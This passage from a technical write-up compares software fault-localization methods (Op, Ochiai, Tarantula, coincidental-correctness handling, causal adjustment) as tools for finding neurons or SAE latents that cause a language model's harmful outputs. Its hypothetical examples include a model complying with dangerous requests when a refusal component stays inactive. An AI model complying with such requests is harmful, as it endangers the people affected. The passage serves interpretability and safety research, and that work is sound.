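| Op | 5.33% | 4.76% |
| DStar | 5.44% | 4.04% |
| Ochiai | 5.48% | 4.05% |
| Barinel | 5.96% | 4.16% |
| Tarantula | 6.02% | 4.29% |

Op was the best of these formulas on artificial faults but the worst on real ones. Even so, it ranked 65 real faults higher than Ochiai did, 32 lower and the other 226 the same. The differences tended to be larger for the faults that Op ranked lower.

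We would expect this from a formula that puts ef first. If different tests fail because of different faulty statements, no faulty statement has the maximum ef, and Op ranks them all below any harmless code that every failing test runs. Pearson and colleagues note that 76% of real bug fixes change several statements and that 30% add missing code instead of changing existing code. Their breakdown by type of fault fits this explanation. For one-line faults with no missing code, Op averaged 5.42% and Ochiai 5.19%. The gap was much wider for multi-line faults that included missing code, where Op averaged 4.33% and Ochiai 3.10%.

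None of these differences matters much to a developer. Leaving aside how hard each fault was to find, the choice of formula explained no more than 2% of the variation in Pearson and colleagues' results. But in the robot-arm study by Kanwal and colleagues, the choice of formula determined whether the predictions worked at all. That study is the closer comparison for a network because it had no faulty statement to find and almost every run visited certain regions.

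### When a network has two causes of failure

According to Naish and colleagues, the theorem also holds for a program with several faults if the same faulty component was active in every failing run, even if other faults caused some of the failures. But a language model may not meet even this weaker condition. It might give harmful answers to medical questions because of one component and to legal questions because of another. The responsible pattern may also be spread over many neurons, none of which is active in every failing run.

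In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, 100 fail. Component A causes 60 of the failures and component B causes the other 40. Neither is active in a passing run, and they are never active together. Component C is harmless and active in every run.

| Component | ef | ep | nf | np | Op | Ochiai | DStar | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (causes 60 failures) | 60 | 0 | 40 | 900 | 60.0 | 0.775 | 90.0 | 1.000 |
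| B (causes 40 failures) | 40 | 0 | 60 | 900 | 40.0 | 0.632 | 26.7 | 1.000 |
| C (harmless) | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.316 | 11.1 | 0.500 |

Op ranks the harmless component first, by a wide margin. The Bayesian derivation gives A and B zero probability of being faulty, since each was inactive in some failing runs, and leaves C as a suspect. This doesn't refute the theorem, because no faulty component here was active in every failing run, as the theorem requires.

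The problem would be worse in a real network, which may have thousands of components like C. They would all score 99.0, so someone reading down the list would have to go through every one before reaching A.

Ochiai ranks the components correctly here, but only because failures are fairly rare. An always-active component such as C scores the square root of the failure rate, as the cubes did in the robot-arm study. A component that causes some of the failures and is never active in passing runs scores the square root of its share of the failures. So Ochiai ranks such a cause above C only if that share exceeds the failure rate. If ten components each caused 10 of the 100 failures, they would all tie with C at 0.316.

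This also makes Ochiai sensitive to how many passing runs researchers include. If they balanced the data by keeping all 100 failing runs and a random 100 of the passing ones, C's score would rise to 0.707, above B's 0.632, although the network had not changed. Tarantula's scores would not change, but rare components could still tie with A and B.

### Separating the causes

One way to fix Op's ranking is to split the failures by cause. If we compare only A's 60 failures with the passing runs, Op gives A 60.0, C 59.0 and B 0. With only B's 40 failures, it gives B 40.0, C 39.0 and A 0. The theorem's condition holds in each group, and Op ranks the right component first in both.

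Splitting the failures is difficult without already knowing their causes. Naish and colleagues describe work by Jones and colleagues, who grouped failing tests partly by how similar the resulting rankings were. For versions of a program with eight bugs, this cut the total debugging effort by almost 30%. With a language model, one could group harmful answers by topic or by the kind of harm. This would help if different causes produce recognizably different failures, but not much if A and B both produce the same kind of lie.

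We could also rank sets of components rather than single ones. Abreu (2011) describes a method that does this, considering only sets that can explain the failures and ordering them by probability. In the example, both C alone and the pair A and B can explain the failures. If A and B always cause a failure when active, the pair predicts all 1,000 outcomes exactly. C alone fits best with a failure probability of 0.1 per run, which gives the observed outcomes a probability of 0.1^100 × 0.9^900, or about 10^−141. The pair therefore ranks far above C, even if we consider two faults much less likely than one to begin with.

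But the number of sets grows quickly with their size. A model with 100,000 neurons has about 5 billion pairs and 167 trillion sets of three, so an exhaustive search isn't practical even for sets of three. If hundreds of neurons share responsibility for the behavior, the right set would be far too large for such a search to find.

### One wrong label is enough

Op can fail even on a network with a single cause if some pass or fail labels are wrong. Its derivation assumes that the labels are correct, but a language model used as a judge makes errors.

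Suppose component D is the only cause of harmful answers and is active in exactly the 100 runs that produce one. The judge labels all 100 correctly but also marks one of the 900 harmless answers as a failure. D then has ef = 100, nf = 1 and ep = 0, so its Op score is 100. A component that is active in every run has ef = 101 and ep = 899, so it scores 101 − 899/900, or about 100.001. One wrong label out of 1,000 is therefore enough to rank every always-active component above the true cause. The Ochiai scores hardly change, at 0.995 for D and 0.318 for an always-active component.

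The activity threshold causes the same problem. If D's activation has a 99% chance of exceeding the threshold in each failing run, the chance that it does so in all of 100 failing runs is about 37%. With 500 failing runs, the chance is less than 1%. Collecting more data, which would normally make a ranking more reliable, makes Op more likely to reject the right component.

A natural repair is to replace the zero in Kang and colleagues' model with a small probability, e, that a run fails even though the suspected component is inactive. This allows for wrong labels, missed activations and other causes. The product becomes:

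e^nf × (1 − e)^np × p^ef × (1 − p)^ep

In the two-cause example, setting p to 0.5 and e to 0.05 correctly ranks A first, B second and C last. Setting p to 0.1 and e to 0.001 puts C first again. So the repair works, but the ranking now depends on two numbers that someone has to estimate, whereas the original order was the same for every p.

### An inactive neuron can still matter

A statement that a program skips does nothing in that run, so the model can assign zero probability to a run failing without the faulty component. But a neuron with an activation of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5 counts as inactive even though it still adds 0.4 times its direction to the residual stream. SAE latents fit the assumption better because they have a natural zero.

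A component can also cause a failure by staying inactive. Suppose a model receives 1,000 dangerous requests and refuses 900 of them because a particular component becomes active. In the other 100 runs, the component stays at zero and the model complies. The component has ef = 0 and ep = 900, so Op gives it −0.999, the lowest possible score, even though anyone trying to understand the failures would want to know about it first. This resembles a bug caused by missing code, except that in a program one can point to a neighboring line.

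Researchers can fix this by adding components to the list. Naish and colleagues show that a developer can treat any condition in a program as a component by adding an if statement that checks it and does nothing else. For a network, the condition could be "this neuron is below its threshold". In the refusal example, that new component has ef = 100 and ep = 0, and Op ranks it first. Adding these components doubles the length of the list, and so doubles the number of components that can score well by chance.

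### Randomness and repeated prompts

Language models violate the determinism assumption when they sample their answers at random, but this is one of the less serious problems. Kang and colleagues' model already allows the fault to be active in a run that passes, so it doesn't matter much whether the run passed because of the input or the sampling. Researchers do need to record the activations in the same run that produced the answer, or they may match one answer's activations with another's label.

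A constant p is harder to justify because a neuron's effect depends on how active it is and on what the rest of the network is doing. A passing run in which the neuron barely exceeded the threshold is weaker evidence that it is not at fault than one in which it was highly active, but ep counts both the same.

Multiplying probabilities across runs also assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated sampling can badly violate that assumption. If all 100 failing runs are answers to the same prompt, every neuron that responds to the prompt's topic may be active in all of them. The 100 runs would then rule out few more neurons than a single run.

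### How many failing runs it takes

The proofs require at least one failing run, which anyone who has seen the model misbehave already has. A useful ranking needs more failing runs, and how many depends on how often the irrelevant components are active. Suppose 100,000 irrelevant neurons are each active in a random half of the runs. After 10 failing runs on unrelated prompts, about 98 of them will still have nf = 0, and after 20, probably none will.

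Neurons that are active 99% of the time are much harder to eliminate. Out of 100,000 such neurons, about 37,000 would still have nf = 0 after 100 failing runs. If the model misbehaves in one answer out of 10,000, collecting 100 failures would take about a million runs. Raising the threshold would eliminate these neurons sooner, but would also make the responsible neuron more likely to count as inactive in a failing run.

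## What happens when the responsible component is active but the output is acceptable?

A faulty line of code can run without causing a failure, which software engineers call coincidental correctness. Each such run adds 1 to the faulty component's ep, the number of passing runs in which it was active, and so lowers its suspiciousness score. Language models may produce many of these runs, because the same model can answer the same prompt harmfully once and acceptably nine times.

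### From an executed fault to a visible failure

In *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) describe three conditions for a failure. The run must reach the fault, the fault must make the program's internal state wrong, and the wrong state must carry through to the output. Coincidental correctness is weak when the run reaches the fault but the state stays correct, and strong when the state becomes wrong but the output is still right.

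A function that should return the median of three numbers illustrates the weak form of coincidental correctness. Its faulty line returns y where it should return x. For the inputs 3, 3 and 5, x and y are equal, so the test passes. For 2, 1 and 3, the function returns 1 instead of 2. If this is the only failure in a set of six tests that includes both, Tarantula gives the faulty line a suspiciousness score of 0.833. Removing the coincidentally correct test raises the score to 1.000.

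*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the strong form. A function should add 2 to its input and take the remainder after dividing by 4, but it multiplies the input by 3 instead of adding 2. For the input 5, the intermediate value is 15 when it should be 7, but both leave a remainder of 3. For the input 4, the function returns 0 instead of 2. Errors can also cancel out over a longer run. *A practical evaluation of spectrum-based fault localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and colleagues, 2009) describes a sorting routine that swaps the numerators of fractions but not the denominators. It still sorts 4/1, 2/2, 0/1 correctly, because later swaps correct the error.

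Similarly, a component in a language model may push toward a harmful answer while other components push harder the other way, or the model may begin a harmful answer and then stop. But the weak form is much harder to tell from the strong one in a model than in a program. Abou Assi and colleagues detected wrong internal states in programs by having students compare each of 395 bugs with its fix and write a check for it by hand, a comparison that isn't possible for a network.

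### How common it is

Masri, Abou Assi and two colleagues did an early count of coincidentally correct tests, using 148 versions of small Java programs with planted bugs. Of 19,873 tests, 15.7% were coincidentally correct in the strong sense and 56.4% in the weak sense. In one version, 3,133 of the 3,155 tests were coincidentally correct in the strong sense.

The later study by Abou Assi and colleagues used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from six open-source Java projects. They found 930 failing tests, 35,466 strong cases and 56,274 weak ones. Only about 1% of the tests that reached a bug failed. One project, the Closure compiler, dominates these totals. Without it, there were 7.2 strong and 8.3 weak cases for every failing test, so about 6% of the tests that reached a bug failed.

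Coincidental correctness was more common in tests that ran more of the program. Closure's tests called an average of 734 methods each, compared with 9 for the project with the smallest tests. Strong cases also tended to have longer paths from the bug to the output than failing tests did, with more steps that discard information, such as conditions and remainders. Abou Assi and colleagues checked 464 strong cases in two other programs, and in every one the wrong state disappeared only after the faulty function had finished. A language model's answer depends on every layer at every token, so it resembles a test of a whole program more than a test of one function.

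Jahangirova and colleagues studied almost the same set of bugs and found far fewer strong cases, in which a bug makes the internal state wrong but the error disappears before the end of the run. They generated 258,372 runs of individual methods that reached a real bug, and none were strong cases. The bug had a visible effect outside the method in 53.8% of the runs and did not change the internal state in the rest. They then ran the whole Closure compiler on JavaScript files. Of the 528 runs that reached a bug, 424 produced the wrong output and 60 (11.4%) were strong cases.

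The two studies used different inputs and defined failure differently. Jahangirova and colleagues counted any difference between the outputs of the buggy and fixed compilers. Abou Assi and colleagues relied on the developers' own tests, which check only some of the output, so a run could pass with a partly wrong result. Similarly, what counts as a failure for a language model depends on the grader. If the grader checks only for dangerous instructions, it will pass a subtly slanted answer, and the run will count as passing even though the component that caused the slant was active.

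### What it does to the scores

Suppose that one component causes all the failures, and that a fraction p of the runs in which it is active fail. It was active in every failing run, so ef = F, and it was active in F / p runs altogether. Its Ochiai score is therefore

F / √(F × F / p) = √p.

The number of runs in which the component was inactive doesn't affect its score. With the failure shares from Defects4J, a p of 0.06 gives a score of about 0.24, and a p of 0.01 gives 0.10. If the component causes only a share s of the failures and is inactive in the others, its score falls further, to √(s × p).

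Tarantula is less sensitive to p. When ef = F, its score is 1 / (1 + ep / P). If failures are rare, ep / P is close to the share of all runs in which the component is active, so a cause active in 5% of runs scores about 0.95 even if it hardly ever leads to a failure.

Suppose the cause is active in 400 of 1,000 runs and leads to failure in 10% of those 400. The table compares the cause with two harmless components, a symptom and a bystander. The symptom becomes active only after a failure has begun, like a neuron that responds to harmful text the model has already written. The bystander is active in half of the failing runs and in 40 passing ones, perhaps because it responds to a topic that often comes up in the failures.

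| Component | ef | ep | nf | np | Ochiai | Tarantula | Op |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40 | 360 | 0 | 600 | 0.316 | 0.727 | 39.6 |
| Symptom | 40 | 0 | 0 | 960 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 40.0 |
| Bystander | 20 | 40 | 20 | 920 | 0.408 | 0.923 | 20.0 |

All three formulas rank the symptom above the cause. Collecting more runs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same. Ochiai and Tarantula also rank the bystander above the cause. Op does not, because it gives priority to components active in every failing run. But the symptom was also active in every failing run, and in fewer passing runs than the cause, so Op still ranks it first.

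A low score for the responsible component does no harm if every other component scores lower. Abreu and colleagues found that Ochiai could rule out over 80% of a program's blocks on average, even when the test results were a poor guide to whether the fault had run, and that it consistently outperformed the other formulas they compared. They attribute this to Ochiai being more sensitive to activity in failing runs than in passing ones, which suits faults that often run harmlessly. But their programs had only 20 to 777 blocks. A component outranks the cause under Ochiai whenever its share of the failures, multiplied by the share of its active runs that failed, is greater than p. When p is only 0.1, a model with 100,000 neurons is likely to have many that meet this condition.

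### The same prompt with different outcomes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler draws one according to those probabilities. Suppose a component gives a harmful opening a 10% chance on a certain prompt. About one in ten answers to that prompt will be harmful. The component does the same thing each time, so the nine passing runs are no evidence that it is harmless.

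In most language models, each position can use information only from earlier positions, so the model's answer can't change the activations on the prompt's tokens. Those activations are identical in all ten runs, apart from tiny rounding differences, so they can help predict which prompts are risky but not which answer to a given prompt will fail.

A researcher might collect equal numbers of passing and failing answers to every prompt, say five of each, so that neurons don't score well just because they respond to a topic that is common in the failing runs. But if a component is active on a prompt whether the answer passes or fails, that prompt adds five to both its ef and its ep. Every component then has ef = ep, and F = P, so Tarantula gives 0.5 to every component that is active on at least one prompt, and the scores can't be used to rank them.

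The other formulas still produce a ranking, but it depends only on how often each component is active:

- Ochiai = √(ef / 2F)
- DStar = ef² / F
- Op = ef × P / (P + 1)

Under Ochiai, a component that is active on every prompt scores 0.707 and one that is active on a tenth of them scores 0.224, regardless of what either component does. This is easy to miss because the scores look like an ordinary ranking with a clear top-ranked component.

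Measuring activations on the answer's tokens brings back a difference between passing and failing runs, but that difference starts with random sampling. If the sampler draws "Sure" in one run and "Sorry" in another, the activations differ from the next step on because the words drawn so far differ. The top-ranked neurons may then be ones that detect agreement or dangerous content in the text so far, which makes them symptoms like the one in the table.

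Some of these neurons may still affect what comes next. A neuron that responds to "Sure" could help keep the model going once it has agreed to a harmful request, in which case suppressing it might prevent some failures, but a neuron that only detects the word would have the same spectrum. Using only the first token or two of each answer would exclude reactions to long harmful passages, but even the first token's activations reflect the word the sampler drew.

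### Removing or relabeling suspect runs

The usual remedy in software is to remove coincidentally correct tests or relabel them as failures. *Theoretical Analysis and Empirical Study on the Impact of Coincidental Correct Test* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also describes a milder version that gives suspect tests less weight. The hard part is finding these tests without knowing where the fault is.

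Most methods look for passing tests that resemble failing ones. *FPA-Debug* (Feyzi, Nikravan and Parsa, 2016) first groups tests that executed similar parts of the program, then relabels a passing test as a failure if it lands in a group with failing tests. The abstract of *Prevalence of coincidental correctness and mitigation of its impact on fault localization* reports the accuracy of such detection over 105 sets of tests. The better technique had 9% false negatives and 30% false positives, so it missed few coincidentally correct tests but wrongly suspected many others.

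Feyzi and Parsa (2018), in *Kernel-based Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases to Improve Fault Localization Effectiveness*, compared the order in which runs executed parts of the program, as well as which parts they executed. They measured the similarity of two runs by the number and length of the stretches of execution they shared. They then used this similarity to train a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate passing runs from failing ones. The method labeled a passing run coincidentally correct if the classifier placed it with the failing runs. About 87% of the runs it labeled this way were coincidentally correct, and it found about 89% of all such runs. The corresponding figures for the clustering method they compared it with were 78% and 69%.

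After relabeling, a developer had to read 12% to 18% fewer statements to reach the fault, depending on the formula and on how ties were broken. For Ochiai, the fault moved up the ranking in about 77% of the program versions and down in the other 23%, although the losses were smaller than the gains.

Even detecting every coincidentally correct test may not help much. *How detrimental is coincidental correctness to coverage-based fault detection and localization?* (2021) tested 52 fault localization formulas on Defects4J with and without these tests. The tests seriously harmed 11 formulas and mildly harmed 37, including the nine that are the most popular or effective. Removing the tests made the rankings worse for a considerable number of programs.

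One explanation for such losses, from Wu and colleagues, is that programs often have several faults. Suppose a passing test runs fault B but not fault A. Removing that test lowers the ep of every correct statement it ran, so those statements become more suspicious. A's counts stay the same, so A can drop in the ranking. In one of their examples, with five statements and two faults, removing a single coincidentally correct test put a correct statement in first place, ahead of the fault that had mostly ranked first.

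The proposed solution is to group the failing tests by cause and then, for each group, remove only the passing tests that ran the fault that caused its failures. This improved the rankings in a simulation, but applying it to a language model again requires splitting the failures by cause.

### Why resemblance is weak evidence in a network

These methods assess a passing run by how closely it resembles the failing ones, then use that assessment to identify what the failing runs have in common. In a program with one fault, there is independent reason to expect this to work, because every failing run executed the faulty statement and a passing run that followed nearly the same path probably did too. In a network, though, two runs can have similar activations because both are about medicine or both answers are long, whether or not the responsible component was active in either.

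To see the consequences, we can add a harmless topic neuron to the example with 1,000 runs. It is active in 30 of the 40 failing runs and in 270 passing runs on the same topic. The cause is active in 100 of those 270. Because most failures share this topic, a clustering method might well mark all 270 passing runs as suspect. The table shows the Ochiai scores for each way of treating these runs.

| Treatment of the 270 passing runs | Cause | Topic neuron |
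|---|---|---|
| Keep as passing | 0.316 | 0.274 |
| Remove | 0.365 | 0.866 |
| Relabel as failing | 0.398 | 0.984 |

The cause ranked above the topic neuron before the correction and far below it afterward. If the clustering had instead marked the 360 passing runs in which the cause was active, relabeling them would have given the cause a perfect score. So the corrected ranking depends largely on which similarities the clustering detected.

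Feyzi and Parsa could measure their method's mistakes because they knew where the faults were. Someone studying misaligned behavior usually doesn't know this, and a higher top score after relabeling would look like success whether or not the method had made mistakes. The grader was also right that those 270 answers were acceptable, so relabeling them replaces a correct description of the output with a false one.

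### Using failure rates instead of pass or fail labels

Language models allow a different remedy because a researcher can run the same prompt many times. Instead of labeling each answer, the researcher can estimate how often each prompt leads to a failure and compare that rate with the activations on the prompt. This doesn't help with a deterministic program, which fails on a given input either every time or never.

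Suppose the 1,000 runs were ten answers to each of 100 prompts. The cause is active on 40 prompts, each with a 10% failure rate, and inactive on the other 60, where the failure rate is zero. The correlation between the cause's activity and failure is 0.25 across individual runs, but rises to 1 when we compare its activity with each prompt's true failure rate. The acceptable answers no longer count against the cause, because each one is part of its prompt's 10% failure rate.

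Using only activations on the prompt's tokens excludes activity caused by a harmful answer, because the model hasn't written the answer yet. But the method also misses any component that becomes active only after the model has started to answer.

Estimating the failure rates takes many samples. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of producing no failures in ten answers, so about 14 of the cause's 40 prompts would look safe. With 50 answers, the chance falls to 0.5%. If the true rate is 1%, a researcher needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. When a failure depends on a recognizable opening, such as agreeing to a dangerous request, the researcher can avoid much of this sampling by reading the probability of that opening directly from the model.

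Failure rates remove sampling noise, but they don't distinguish components active on the same prompts. If the 40 risky prompts are all about medicine and the other 60 are not, a neuron that detects medical topics will also have a correlation of 1. To separate it from the responsible component, a researcher would need medical prompts on which that component is inactive, statistical control for the topic, or an intervention.

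## Can pass and fail statistics alone separate causes from symptoms?

A harmless neuron that detects medical topics can predict failure if most of the risky prompts are about medicine. The topic is then a confounder, meaning that it influences both the neuron's activity and the outcome, so the two are associated even if neither causes the other.

Statisticians have ways of removing a confounder's influence from recorded data, and debugging researchers have used them since 2010. They need to know what the confounders are, and they need runs in which the component varies while the confounders stay the same. A program's source code helps a great deal with this. For a neural network, recorded activations and outputs do not in general determine what an intervention would do, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

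### Adjusting for the structure of a program

Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010) wanted to estimate how much executing a statement raises the chance of failure. A suspiciousness score is a biased estimate of this because some statements control whether others run. To reduce the bias, they fit a separate regression for each statement:

Y = a + τT + bC + error

Y is 1 if the run fails, T is 1 if the run executes the statement, and C is 1 if the run executes the condition that directly controls the statement. The coefficient τ is the statement's new score.

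An invented five-line program should give members 10% off but gives them 20%. Lines 2 and 3 run only for members, and line 4 runs only for members' gifts. Of 100 test runs, 40 are for members. Ten of these pass because the item is free, so its price is zero with either discount, and the other 30 fail. Half of the runs in each of these two groups are for gifts.

| Line | Code | ef | ep | Tarantula | Ochiai | τ |
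|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | if member | 30 | 70 | 0.500 | 0.548 | none |
| 2 (faulty) | price = 0.8 * price | 30 | 10 | 0.875 | 0.866 | 0.75 |
| 3 | if gift | 30 | 10 | 0.875 | 0.866 | 0.75 |
| 4 | label = "gift" | 15 | 5 | 0.875 | 0.612 | 0.00 |
| 5 | return price | 30 | 70 | 0.500 | 0.548 | none |

Line 4 can't affect the price, yet Tarantula gives it the same score as the fault. Of the runs that execute line 4, 75% fail, compared with 19% of the runs that skip it. But most of the runs that skip it are for non-members, who never get the wrong discount. Among the runs that reach line 3, 15 of the 20 that execute line 4 fail, and so do 15 of the 20 that skip it, so τ for line 4 is zero. Lines 2 and 3 still tie because they run in the same tests, and lines 1 and 5 have no τ because they run in every test.

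The regression assumes that executing a faulty statement causes a failure and that the controlling condition is the only confounder. *ACDC* (Abou Assi, Trad and Masri, 2017) points out that these assumptions may not hold. Coincidental correctness, where a run executes the faulty statement but still passes, contradicts the first.

A small change to the program breaks the second assumption. Suppose line 3 is "if price > 0" and line 4 is "label = paid". Line 4 now runs in all 30 failing runs and in none of the passing ones. Both formulas give it 1.000, and its τ is 1, compared with 0.75 for the fault, although line 4 still has no effect on the price. The price is the confounder. It determines both whether line 4 runs and whether the wrong discount shows, but a record of executed lines doesn't include it.

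Even so, in Baah and colleagues' tests on 168 faulty versions of nine programs, the adjusted method located faults significantly better than existing correlation-based scores did.

### Matching similar runs and recording values

In *Mitigating the confounding effects of program dependences for effective fault localization* (2011), the same three researchers accounted for wider patterns of dependence. *Reducing confounding bias in predicate-level statistical debugging metrics* (Gore and Reynolds, 2012) applied causal adjustment to conditions, and *MFL* (2013) applied it to whole methods. In *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering*, Siebert (2022) counted 16 fault localization papers that used causal graphs, 14 of which directly extended the work of Baah and colleagues.

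Some of these methods match runs instead of fitting a regression. *Inforence* (Feyzi and Parsa, 2017) estimates the probability that a run executes a given statement, based on which of that statement's direct dependencies the run executed. It then pairs runs that executed the statement with runs that didn't but had a similar probability, discards runs without a good match, and compares how often each group failed.

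Even an adjusted score can mislead if it evaluates statements one at a time and a failure needs several of them together. Feyzi and Parsa describe a small calculator that fails only when a faulty line 9 sets a value and line 15 then uses it. Ochiai gives a correct line the highest score, 0.87, while lines 9 and 15 score 0.81. Feyzi and Parsa's method first looks for groups of statements that jointly predict failure, then estimates causal effects, and it ranks lines 9 and 15 at the top.

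Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021), in *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques*, adjusted for the values of variables as well as for which lines ran. Their tool, UniVal, works in four steps:

1. Turn each condition into a variable that is true or false, and record the value of every variable in each run.
2. For each assignment, train a random forest (a prediction method that averages many decision trees) to predict failure from the assigned value and the variables used to compute it.
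3. Replace the assigned value with other values, leave the remaining variables as recorded, and average the predicted failure rates over all runs.
4. Score the assignment by the largest difference between two of these averages.

One faulty version of the Closure compiler has a condition with < where it should have ≤. Ochiai and DStar ranked this condition 17th, tied with 23 other variables, while UniVal ranked it fifth overall and first among the conditions. Küçük and colleagues then stopped adjusting for the faulty condition when scoring a correct loop condition that it controls. The loop condition's score rose from 0.001 to 0.01, and it ranked above the faulty condition, partly because the faulty condition's own score fell from 0.086 to 0.005. The paper doesn't explain that drop.

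They also compared methods on 800 faulty versions of real programs from Defects4J:

| Method | Average share of code read before the fault | Faults in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| UniVal | 10% | 675 |
| Baah and colleagues' regression, with variables added | 16% | 606 |
| Ochiai | 17% | 518 |
| DStar | 18% | 521 |
| Predicate switching | 38% | 336 |

UniVal clearly did best, but its lead over Ochiai reflects both adjustment and more detailed data. The adjusted regression barely improved on Ochiai's average, although it put many more faults in the top ten. Predicate switching, which forces conditions to come out differently, did worst even though it was the only one of these methods that intervened on the program. It can score only conditions, so for faults outside conditions the study measured how soon a developer would reach the nearest condition.

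Adjustment is easiest when the runs being compared are already similar. In 228 program versions with a faulty condition, Küçük and colleagues measured how much the variables feeding the condition differed between runs where it was true and runs where it was false. Larger differences were associated with having to read more code to find the fault with both UniVal and Ochiai, though UniVal usually required less.

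### When there are no runs to compare

Siebert gives the general formula for adjusting for a confounder C:

P(fail | do(T = 1)) = Σ_c P(fail | T = 1, C = c) × P(C = c)

The "do" means that someone sets T to 1 rather than just observing that it is 1. The right-hand side uses only recorded data. It averages the failure rates at each value of C, weighted by how common that value is. To compare this with T = 0, we need runs with T = 1 and runs with T = 0 at every value of C, a condition called positivity. Here, that means each component must sometimes be active and sometimes inactive at every setting of its confounders.

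The five-line program violates positivity because line 4 can never run unless line 3 does. This violation is structural, meaning no test could supply the missing combination. Bai, Sun and Podgurski (2015) proved in *The Importance of Being Positive in Causal Statistical Fault Localization* that structural violations don't harm Baah and colleagues' regression, but that random ones may. In the first version of the program, the 60 non-member runs only set a baseline, and the estimate for line 4 comes entirely from member runs. A random violation would occur if every member order in the tests happened to be a gift. Lines 3 and 4 would then always run together, and the regression couldn't separate their effects.

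Abou Assi and colleagues describe a chain in which every failing run executes a faulty step followed by two correct ones, while passing runs stop before the fault. Correlation gives all three steps the same score, but the researchers argue that a causal method would rank the faulty step first. Because the three steps always run together, the test results can't distinguish them, so that ranking has to come from knowing which step depends on which.

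Transformers violate positivity much more thoroughly. A neuron computes its activation from the residual stream, and the same vector also influences the output by other routes, so every number in it is a potential confounder. Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, has 2,304 such numbers at each position. Once we fix them all, the neuron has only one possible activation. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x − y). Its activation is 1.5 in every run where x = 1 and y = 0.5, so recording runs on more prompts would never show what the model would have done with those inputs and an activation of zero.

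Programs are deterministic too, but Baah and colleagues' regression avoids the problem by recording only whether the controlling condition ran, not its result. If we had adjusted for whether the order was a gift, whether line 4 ran would never have varied among the runs we compared. UniVal adjusts for the variables that determine each value, so its random forest has to estimate from runs in which those variables were different. Those estimates were good enough to rank faults well, but an assignment in a program usually depends on a few variables, while a neuron depends on thousands of numbers.

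We could adjust for fewer variables, for example by comparing only prompts on the same topic and of similar length. A neuron may be active on some medical prompts and inactive on others, which restores positivity. But any confounder we leave out can still distort the result, and a model, unlike a program, has no short list of controlling conditions to adjust for.

The alternative is to create the missing runs by intervening. Some debugging tools now combine statistics with interventions. For example, *Prosecutor*, by Baradaran, Huang and colleagues, estimates from recorded runs how likely each statement and value is to be wrong, then confirms or rejects these estimates with experiments on the program.

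### What recorded activations leave open

Guo and colleagues asked whether statistics that link SAE latents to an output can predict the effect of changing those latents. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents with FDFI, a statistical measure of importance that accounts for correlations between latents. Ablating the top-ranked latent changed the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their overall results and required it to favor attribution, so we can't infer from it how common such cases are.

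Their general argument treats all the activations in a run as one long vector, H. F(H) is the output, in their case the log-probability of the correct answer, and Δ(H) is the edit that an intervention makes to H. The attribution is the first-order estimate of the edit's average effect:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes with each activation, and one backward pass computes it for a given prompt.

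Two neurons can have the same activation in every recorded run, so that H = (X, X). If only the second affects the output, with F(x) = x₂, then raising the first alone does nothing. In another model, with F(x) = x₁, only the first affects the output. Both models give identical outputs whenever the neurons agree, so no statistic computed from the recorded runs can distinguish the two models.

Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 extends this argument to any number of activations. Let V contain every direction in which the recorded activations vary, meaning the differences between runs and all combinations of those differences. In the two-neuron example, V contains only multiples of (1, 1). Now choose a direction ζ at right angles to V and a recorded activation vector x₀, and define a second response function:

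F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₀)

In every recorded run, x − x₀ lies in V, so the added term is zero and the output is unchanged. But the gradient changes by ζ, so the attribution changes by ū · ζ, where ū is the average edit. If ū lies outside V, we can choose ζ to give the attribution any value, positive or negative. The effect of the full edit changes by the same amount, so the problem isn't limited to first-order estimates. In the two-neuron example, ζ = (1, −1) turns F(x) = x₂ into F(x) = x₁.

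With n runs, V has at most n − 1 dimensions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length, each with at most 11 prompts. V therefore had at most ten dimensions, and more than 99.9% of the typical steering edit's length lay outside it. Groups this small make that result almost inevitable. A large and varied set of prompts might cover every direction. This argument would then no longer apply, but a statistical score could still be wrong for other reasons.

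The proposition is about what can be determined from the records alone. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient and find out which of the two neurons matters.

### Three ways for a probe to be wrong

To measure how far statistics and interventions disagree, Guo and colleagues used a linear probe. It is a regression of the output on one latent's score, which measures how far the activations at the last prompt position point in that latent's direction. Multiplying the regression's slope, β, by the average change that an edit makes to the score gives the change in output that the probe implies, ρ. Their Theorem 1 splits the probe's error exactly into three terms:

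ρ − α = s + c − e

- s = ρ − v · γ, the Stein residual
- c = (v − ū) · γ, the omitted-variable term
- e = E[(Δ(H) − ū) · (∇F(H) − γ)], the edit-gradient covariance

Here γ is the average gradient. The edit changes the score by some amount, and v is the change in all the activations that normally accompanies a score change of that amount in the recorded runs.

The Stein residual arises when the output is a curved function of the activations. Suppose an activation is −1 in half the runs and 1 in the others, and the output is its cube. The output then equals the activation in every run, so the probe's slope is 1. But at both points the output changes three times as fast as the activation, so for a steering edit of size one, ρ is 1 and α is 3. The residual is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations, or if the activations follow a joint normal distribution that varies in every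 direction.

The omitted-variable term is a form of confounding. In the two-neuron example, the second neuron rises by 1 in the data whenever the first does, so v = (1, 1), while an edit to the first neuron alone is (1, 0). The probe attributes the second neuron's effect to the first, so ρ is 1 and α is 0. This kind of overlap seems to be severe in real models. A standard measure of it, the variance inflation factor, equals 1 when a latent's score is uncorrelated with everything else. Guo and colleagues' approximate estimates had medians of 78 to 142 in the four models they studied.

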